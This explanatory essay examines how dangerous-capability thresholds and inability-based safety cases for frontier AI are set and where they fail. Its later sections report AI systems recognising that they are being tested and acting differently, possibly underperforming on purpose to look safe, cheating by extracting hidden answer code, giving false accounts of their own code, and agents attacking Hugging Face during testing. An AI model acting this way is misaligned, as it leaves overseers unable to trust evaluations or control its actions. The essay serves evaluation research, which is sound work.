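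OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives Pachocki's figures. The perplexities are correct only if he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
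| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further new abilities expected |

These numerical changes are small for such large differences in ability. As the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the right token rises from 37% to 50%.

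Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these values. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of catastrophe from AI, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. A limit at 0.70 might still be prudent, but perplexity alone gives no reason to choose 0.70 over 0.72.

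Mint's *Explained* reports four weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki himself lists. The most serious for a safety threshold is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so a perplexity limit would have treated the two models the same way.

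Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies train and test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, warns that changing the token vocabulary alone can lower the score. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, with a negative logarithm of 20. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. The two models predict the passage equally well, yet their scores differ by as much as those of GPT-3.5 and the models with the new abilities in mathematics. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but not the effect of different data. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for the new tokens the company introduced with GPT-4o.

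Nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero, and Pachocki expects that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements will mean ever larger gains in intelligence. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20% of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 5% if it were 0.3. So even the difference in capability between two proposed limits is uncertain.

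The remaining weakness Pachocki identifies in perplexity is that it doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that this is because a more confident model can get a better score while being less accurate. In an invented example, two models each make two predictions, choosing between two possible tokens each time. The cautious model gives the right token a 60% probability both times, so it picks correctly twice. The bold model gives it 99% and then 45%, so it picks the wrong token the second time, but it still has the better (lower) perplexity, 1.50 against 1.67.

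Other replies were more favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. A commentator who posts as Tenobrus thought it much better than compute, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

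Perplexity's one clear use here is during pretraining, when an unusually low value could prompt a developer to start dangerous-capability tests earlier than planned, though it wouldn't show which tests to run.

### Written descriptions of dangerous abilities

Company frameworks mostly define thresholds in words. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" level for hacking at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework sets its level at a model that gives enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's wording describes what the model can do, while DeepMind's describes the harm that would result. Anterola and colleagues observe that one model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching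 DeepMind's.

Loose wording can make a threshold almost unusable. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Opus 4.7 model and "many models already" gave the significant help described in its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if the threshold was read literally. It considered that reading too literal, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text.

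Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, had tried to deal with this problem earlier, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A tripwire is his term for a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly protections. He proposed five criteria for choosing one:

- A plausible account connects the ability to harm.
- Reducing the risk could require difficult protections, since developers should simply adopt easy ones early.
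- Without those protections, there is a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

This produced six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: giving a non-expert advice as good as a human expert's, and raising moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a top team. Two concern hacking: raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services, and greatly speeding up the discovery of serious software flaws. The other two are making political or commercial persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

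Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If the tripwire is helping a non-expert make a weapon, the limit eval might have the model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory project that is just as difficult. If the model passes, no practical test could still provide reassurance, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability. An easier test is useful if failing it is good evidence that the model would also fail the limit eval. Defining a limit eval gives phrases like "significantly help" a more definite meaning, although Karnofsky calls his proposals a sketch and leaves detailed estimates of harm to others.

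### From expected harm to a hacking threshold

Anterola and colleagues attempt such estimates. They want minimum thresholds that apply to every company and that outsiders can check. For deliberate misuse, they calculate the expected harm from each type of attack:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

The estimate for hacking starts with what cybercrime would cost without AI, which is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this total among ten types of attack. Ransomware against large companies, for example, accounts for $100 billion, based on 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each.

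The next step is to estimate how much harm a particular model adds. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. They assume that it would lead to 10% more ransomware attempts against large companies, or 5,000 extra attempts a year. For the success rate, they use a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the model completed in 6 of 10 runs. At $4 million per successful attack, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The same calculation for all ten types gives $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model through a public interface.

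They then adjust the total for who has access:

| Access | Added harm per year | Range, from the uncertain cost of cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
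| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The benchmark for these estimates is $1 billion in damage, one of the criteria for a catastrophic risk in California's SB-53 law and New York's RAISE Act. Getting the estimated damage below that would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The comparison is loose, because the California figure refers to the damage from one incident, while the estimates add up a year of mostly small crimes.

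Anterola and colleagues propose a lowest capability threshold of any full completion of the 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. They chose it because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because the first two to do so, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, were the ones that OpenAI and AISI had separately identified as marking a meaningful change. They say the threshold doesn't depend on their dollar estimate of harm. By that estimate, a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, nearly all from phishing, email fraud and simple malware, which would put it far above a threshold set at $1 billion. The harm estimate is more useful for deciding who should have access to a model than for setting a capability threshold.

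They also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to try to stop the result from depending on one lucky run. But with the interval they use (Clopper–Pearson), a single success always meets that requirement. For example, one completion in ten runs gives a lower bound of about 0.25%.

An advantage of the threshold is that everyone can check it in the same way. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking at that point, so the result required no action. Under a common threshold, both companies would have had to act. The test will not separate strong models for long, though. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra was solving AISI's harder Zero Energy network in every completed run. Anterola and colleagues propose higher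 thresholds for finding software flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended targets.

Karnofsky's criteria would produce a lower total, because he excludes harms that society could contain once they became visible. His example is AI-assisted fraud, which banks would counter with better detection. Crimes of roughly this kind account for about 73% of the $67.9 billion, and removing them leaves $18.25 billion. Anterola and colleagues also consider the possibility of better defenses, since their main estimate assumes that AI gives defenders no help.

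Most of the remaining inputs are guesses, and Anterola and colleagues label them as such. They chose figures for the ten types of attack that would add up to $500 billion, and set the access multipliers without measurements. Replacing the multipliers would take data on how often criminals pass identity checks, get past a model's refusals, steal accounts or steal the model itself. Even the success rate is unsettled, because multiplying their estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulation.

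A larger omission is that the formula counts only attempts by people. Its estimate for a model used only inside its company is close to zero because it allows for rogue employees, hackers and theft of the model, but not for the model attacking someone by itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer was involved, and the formula would have made them look safest in that setting.

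### Why biology has no number yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but they do not complete the calculation. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning and acquiring materials to delivery and avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. A model's effect depends on which stage it helps with. If planning already succeeds half the time, perfect advice on planning can at most double the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If preparing the weapon succeeds one time in a hundred, help that raises this to one in ten makes the attack ten times more likely to succeed.

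The available tests mostly cover the wrong part of that calculation, because few deal with preparation or delivery, where physical skill is still the main obstacle. Models have saturated tests of planning knowledge, and on a test of practical virology the best models score about 52%, against 22% for experts. In Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model, participants' scores on written protocols were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. A model could also have recognised the trial and held back.

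Anterola and colleagues specify a future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, which they have not yet done, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainty. The threshold would apply if a high-end result (the 90th percentile) showed the chance of a successful attack rising by more than an agreed factor, such as two, and if the gain came from acquisition, preparation or delivery.

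Better surveys of experts would help only to a limited extent. Researchers can check forecasts of cybercrime against actual breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times to check forecasts of them the same way. Anterola and colleagues also warn that the physical obstacles are weakening as laboratory robots and automated design tools take over work that used to require trained people.

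### Measuring the speed of AI research

Automated AI research could cause harm in so many ways that Anterola and colleagues don't try to estimate the harm. They base the threshold on the speed of progress instead, and set it at five times the earlier rate for at least three months.

The proposed threshold comes from reconciling the companies' own definitions. Anthropic's is double the normal rate of progress, which over a year gives one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, the extra progress is 4 × ¼, or also one year. The proposed threshold uses the faster version because it is the least strict, so any company should be able to accept it.

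The test divides a company's gain in ECI score between two of its leading models by the time between them. Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview came 134 days later and scored 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier Claude models was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast as before. To cross the threshold over the same 134 days, Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of 30 points instead of 16.

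Anterola and colleagues therefore place Mythos Preview below the threshold. By then, however, Anthropic's progress already exceeded the doubled rate in the company's own definition. It didn't count only because the faster rate hadn't lasted long enough and it was unclear whether AI had caused it. The index can jump because AI did the research or because the company bought more chips, and separating the two would take data on staff and computing that companies rarely publish. The measure also lags, because it records how quickly people and older models produced the new model, before the new model had contributed anything.

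Karnofsky's version of this tripwire uses either a similar test of acceleration, measured against 2022–2024, or a direct test of whether AI could do all the work of a top company's research teams at a similar cost. The direct test could give an earlier warning, but it would require testing AI on research projects that take months to finish.

### One model on both sides of the line

Mythos Preview shows why a single threshold can't work for every risk. It was above the proposed threshold for hacking and below the one for AI research, and biology had no agreed threshold. A single limit on general ability, set low enough to catch the model's hacking ability, would also have changed the evaluation methods for AI research, even though the model was below the threshold for that risk. A limit set for AI research would have missed the hacking. The risks are also measured in different units: dollars,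 casualties and a rate of progress.

Even a separate threshold for each risk wouldn't show which failure mechanism applies. A model that can complete a network attack can do so for a criminal or without being asked, and its completion rate is the same in both cases. Engineers avoid this problem by deriving a column's critical slenderness from the formulas for yielding and buckling. They calculate the load at which the column would fail in each way, and the smaller load shows which failure will happen.

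Evaluators could do something similar with estimated harm if they calculate it separately for each mechanism. Anterola and colleagues' formula could include attacks that a model starts itself. The number of attempts would be the number of tasks that give the model an opportunity to attack, multiplied by the fraction in which it does. Suppose a company's agents do 10 million long tasks a year, half of their attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million. If the agents start an attack in one task in a million, the expected harm is $50 million a year. If they start one in every 10,000 tasks, it is $5 billion, which could make the models' own actions a bigger danger than criminals with restricted access.

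The agents are equally capable at both rates, so only a propensity evaluation could distinguish the two cases. A capability threshold can still mark the point where unauthorised action becomes a serious possibility, because a model that can't complete an attack adds nothing to this total, however often it attempts one.

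## When does a low score on a dangerous-capability test show that a model is safe?

A low score can support an inability argument, the argument that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. For example, a developer has to make several assumptions to conclude from a poor result on hacking puzzles that criminals couldn't use the model to attack a power station. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the score doesn't support the conclusion.

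### From a threat to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the whole argument for hacking. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Threat scenario: the developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical person who is not a hacking expert uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
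2. Ability: the model would have to help that person perform like a cybersecurity apprentice, a higher tier of attacker.
3. Proxy task: testers replace the real attack with "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. Elicitation: testers run the model in several set-ups, such as automated runs and experiments with human users, and document that they followed best practice in drawing out its full ability.
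5. Low score: in no set-up does the model enable the person to match an apprentice.
6. Conclusion: the model does not create an unacceptable risk through this scenario.

A developer can't test every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues start with the scenarios that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that attacks have roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a reason to doubt this, noting that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

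The shortcut also covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. Under the template, the developer watches for new kinds of attack after release and, if one appears, revises the safety case and responds. So even a safety case based on inability depends partly on how well the developer can react. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't withdraw it, and so has to look much further ahead in the original analysis.

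A defeater is a reason such an argument might fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist of defeaters for hacking, and two are easy to overlook. The testers may have designed the evaluation on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability in question, which makes the argument circular. Or "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, may mean one thing in the conclusion and another in the evidence.

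Goemans and colleagues don't attach a probability to their conclusion. They say that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit on risk, and that linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than exists. Without such a number, evaluators have no common unit for checking whether two methods agree at a threshold.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Evaluators don't need to fully simulate an attack for every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, describes three common approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

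| Assessment | What evaluators do | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe | The earlier judgement was right, and the benchmarks track dangerous abilities |
| Bottleneck | Test for a specific skill that attackers lack, such as laboratory technique | Experts have identified a real obstacle |
| Threat simulation | Have people rehearse a large part of the attack safely, with and without the model | The rehearsal resembles the attack, and enough people take part |

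For a model well behind the best ones, a relative assessment is usually enough. If the model is too capable for that, evaluators look for a remaining bottleneck, and if they can't find one, they simulate the threat. The Forum notes that in practice, evaluators often run several kinds of test at once instead of following this order.

Companies still use relative arguments for strong models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released generally and judged to pose very low alignment risk. The comparison saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

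A relative assessment isn't always an inability argument. If a new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, that is evidence of inability. But the Forum also accepts a new model that is about as capable as an older one that needed safeguards, provided the developer gives it similar safeguards. The new model's safety then depends on its safeguards, and comparing the models' capabilities doesn't test whether the safeguards work. Small capability gains can also add up over repeated comparisons. If each of ten successive models is 5% better than the one before, the last is 63% better than the model that evaluators originally judged safe.

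### What zero successes can prove

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 100 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that testers can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 100 attempts the result is about 3%. That sounds low, but an attacker may also be able to try many times.

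| Attempts in the test, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance, at that rate, that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

Testers need thousands of attempts to be confident that an attacker with 100 tries will probably fail every time, though some attackers would get far fewer tries. The long simulated attacks that most closely resemble real ones are expensive, and AISI typically reports about ten runs of each.

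The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because attempts are rarely independent. A badly worded prompt can make the model fail all 100 times for the same reason, and running it another 900 times would only make the testers more confident in the wrong conclusion. More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but only better elicitation can correct this kind of mistake.

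Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests judging whether elicitation is good enough against human attackers by comparing the testers with the people they stand in for. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the team can repeat its tests as new techniques appear. But once anyone can download the model, the testers would have to stand in for everyone in the field who might improve it.

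Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current methods cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Redwood Research regards the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question. Redwood's view seems right for a company's ordinary decisions, where a dangerous ability only has to be unlikely enough, but Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies to anyone who treats a low score as proof.

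### A trial with 153 novices

The most informative published simulation of a biological threat shows how hard it is to interpret a negative result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups could use the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help without them.

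The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to complete three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI access succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

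This rules out a very large effect under the trial's conditions. If AI had multiplied the success rate by five, about 25 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did. It doesn't rule out a doubling, which Anterola and colleagues suggest as a possible threshold for biology. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling with the same kind of test, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

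Other measurements weakly suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

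The difficulty was partly in the models and partly in getting good answers out of them. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AISI found a much larger effect on a different task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. The two findings are compatible because writing a plan and carrying it out take different skills. A developer who tested only completion might have concluded that there was no risk, even though a test of planning would have found a large one.

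Hong and colleagues tested novices who worked alone, using models from summer 2025. Their result can't rule out that the models would substantially help trained biologists or teams, and models have improved a great deal since then. A relative argument could extend the result to a newer model only if that model were no more capable than the ones in the trial.

### When models outgrow the test

An inability argument most obviously fails when the model stops getting low scores. By May 2026, models were reaching that point on AISI's main set of hacking tasks. AISI uses these tasks to estimate models' time horizons at 80% reliability, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes of an expert's working time.

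Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and completed the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. The models now failed so rarely that AISI could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before they became unreliable.

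AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that scores remain comparable over time, and acknowledges that this makes models look weaker than they are. Without the limit, success rates on these tasks were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. In a separate simulation of network attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably have kept improving with more.

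Capping the number of tokens a model can use makes sense for tracking progress, but it would undermine an argument that the model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. To support that argument, testers have to give the model every advantage that a real attacker could, and an attacker can pay for more tokens. A low score on the capped test therefore wouldn't show that a model is safe, though a high score can show that it is dangerous.

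A test can also saturate before testers have a replacement ready. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. Suppose a dangerous attack takes an expert eight hours and the best models can handle two-hour tasks. Models would reach eight hours in 16 months at the slower rate and in a little over nine months at the faster one. AISI took five months just to build Zero Energy, its harder network.

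A developer also can't wait for the next release before testing again. A later version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, completed a simulated attack that every earlier model had failed, including the version AISI tested first.

### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a less visible problem. A score is misleading if the model's beliefs about the test make it perform differently from how it would in real use. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do badly on it, just as a student who knows an exam has started may try harder.

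In early 2025, models rarely mentioned that they might be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Marius Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, studied with OpenAI. These figures come from different models, so they don't show how one system changed over time. Hobbhahn also reported evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness and less when researchers induced it.

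Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe a growing problem with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic found concerning hints of it in Opus 4.8, but only modest effects on behaviour. It reported significant rates in Mythos 5 and said that the model didn't always put its awareness into words. Counting written remarks about being tested can therefore underestimate how often a model recognises a test.

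To look for unspoken awareness, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states. A judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness appears to have shaped a particular choice. In a forum post, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
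|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages aren't comparable with Hobbhahn's, which came from different tests and measured awareness differently. They also don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting that.

The effect doesn't always make a model look safer. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in 57.0–83.7% of test runs that they were being tested, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

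A model's success seemed to depend heavily on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought it had to resist malicious instructions. The researchers could match tests with real cases only approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse than the score.

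Tentative evidence suggests that the effect can appear between two versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that they could complete by cheating, then added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. The comparison comes from a couple of days' work on a single task. If the result holds more widely, testers could have used an openly labelled test on Fable 5.1 without much distortion, but the same test would have badly underestimated cheating by Fable 5.2.

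Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, matters most for propensity evaluations, which have to measure ordinary behaviour, but it affects capability evaluations too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case that combines inability with control, meaning restrictions that should hold even against an uncooperative model. It rates evaluation awareness as a serious, unresolved problem for the inability part and as irrelevant to the control part. Several of the problems it lists would invalidate a case that relied on inability alone.

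### When a model may be holding back

A model could also deliberately score below its ability so that it appears safe. Researchers have shown that this is possible, but nobody knows how often a model would do it if it weren't built to.

Even a moderate chance of it makes a low score much less informative. Suppose that before the test, evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it lacks the ability, it always scores low. If it has the ability, there is a 5% chance that it scores low by accident, perhaps because the testers chose a poor prompt. After a low score, the probability that the model has the ability is:

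(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) = 2.1%

Now suppose that a capable model underperforms on purpose 40% of the time, and that the other 60% of the time it still has the 5% chance of an accident. A capable model then scores low with probability 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 43%, and the calculation becomes:

(0.30 × 0.43) / (0.30 × 0.43 + 0.70) = 15.6%

The same low score now leaves a 15.6% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 2.1%. If accidental low scores are independent, a second low score reduces the 2.1% to 0.1%. But a model that underperforms on purpose may well do so both times, and in that case a second low score only reduces the 15.6% to about 15%.

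What evaluators believed before the test matters as much as the test itself:

| Chance of the ability before the test | After a low score, accidents only | After a low score, with deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 30% | 2% | 16% |
| 60% | 7% | 39% |
| 90% | 31% | 79% |

A low score is therefore most convincing when testers already expected it. If a small model fails a biology test that every model of its size has failed, the result is easy to believe. If one of the strongest models fails a test that its predecessor nearly passed, testers should first suspect a problem with the test. Stronger models are more likely to have the ability to begin with, and they may also be better at recognising and manipulating tests, so they can move both down and to the right in the table.

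The probabilities in the example are invented. In a real case, the 40% would be the most uncertain number. Evaluators can't estimate it from the low score itself, because a model that conceals an ability can get exactly the same score as one that lacks it.

### Training the model before the test

Testers can reduce deliberate underperformance by training the model on the task before testing it. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger sorted evaluations by what testers must assume to trust them. If testers only prompt the model, they must assume it isn't trying to game the test, and they need other evidence for that. If they first train it on the same kind of task, the training should remove a habit of holding back, so they can make the weaker assumption that the model can't undermine the training.

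Hubinger trusts training on worked examples more than training by reward. He expects tests run after training on examples to remain fairly reliable until models are well beyond human ability. Training by reward is more open to interference by the model, but testers can use it for tasks where they can recognise a good answer but can't write one.

Suppose that training removed nine tenths of the deliberate underperformance in the example above. A capable model would then hold back 4% of the time instead of 40%, and a model with a low score would have a 3.6% chance of having the dangerous ability, close to the original 2.1%.

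Redwood Research worries about more mundane failures than a model resisting its training. Worked examples are expensive, so testers may have too few of them. People may also be unable to demonstrate the method that works best for a model. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. If testers trained such an agent to work as people do, it might score lower than it could by working in its own way.

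Hubinger's remedy also works only for capability evaluations, not for propensity evaluations. Training a model to do something shows whether it can, but afterwards nobody can observe whether it would have done so by default. Hubinger sketched a policy with the same division. Capability evaluations are enough while developers expect their next model to be incapable of causing a catastrophe even if it tried. After that, developers also need evidence that the model wouldn't try, and he thought that observing its behaviour would not reliably provide that evidence. Testers would have to understand how the model works internally, and there was no dependable way to measure how well they understood it.

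### High scores lose their meaning too

Cheating can also make a test uninformative, by raising the model's score. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same set-up. On one programming task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR could count these attempts as failures or successes, or discard them. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the model's chance of completing a 40-hour task, using the simple formula for time horizons, 1 / (1 + t/h).

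| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50% | 95% confidence interval | Chance on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 22% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 64% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 87% |

METR doesn't consider any of these results robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR's longest tasks take people about a day, so the two higher figures extend far beyond anything it tested. Discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

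METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest programming but is a poor choice for arguing that a model is incapable of causing harm. A model that steals the answer has failed the assigned task but shown a skill that could be useful in a real attack. A cautious argument would therefore count cheating as success, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol so far beyond the longest task that the test couldn't rule anything out.

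METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of others. The test that METR had designed to measure this ability added little support to the inability argument.

METR found the visible misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection.

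Newer models appear to cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports tests by the company Gray Swan in which cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Better training could explain the low rates, but METR's warning is hard to dismiss. In peralice's tests, a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had given false descriptions of its own code, although the grader had accused it of cheating so rarely that the accusations first looked like mistakes.

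### The 2025 prediction

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail over the following year. He was right about some thresholds but wrong about others. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* had already presented the template by Goemans and colleagues cautiously, describing it as usable for "some current AI systems". Lawrence Chan told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready for what would come next, because tests of safeguards were still rudimentary.

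In biology, the prediction came true for the lower thresholds, which concern help for people with basic training. Several companies began to rely on safeguards, and Anthropic said that it could no longer rule out dangerous help from particular models. In hacking, the prediction came true slightly later, when the first models completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 2026.

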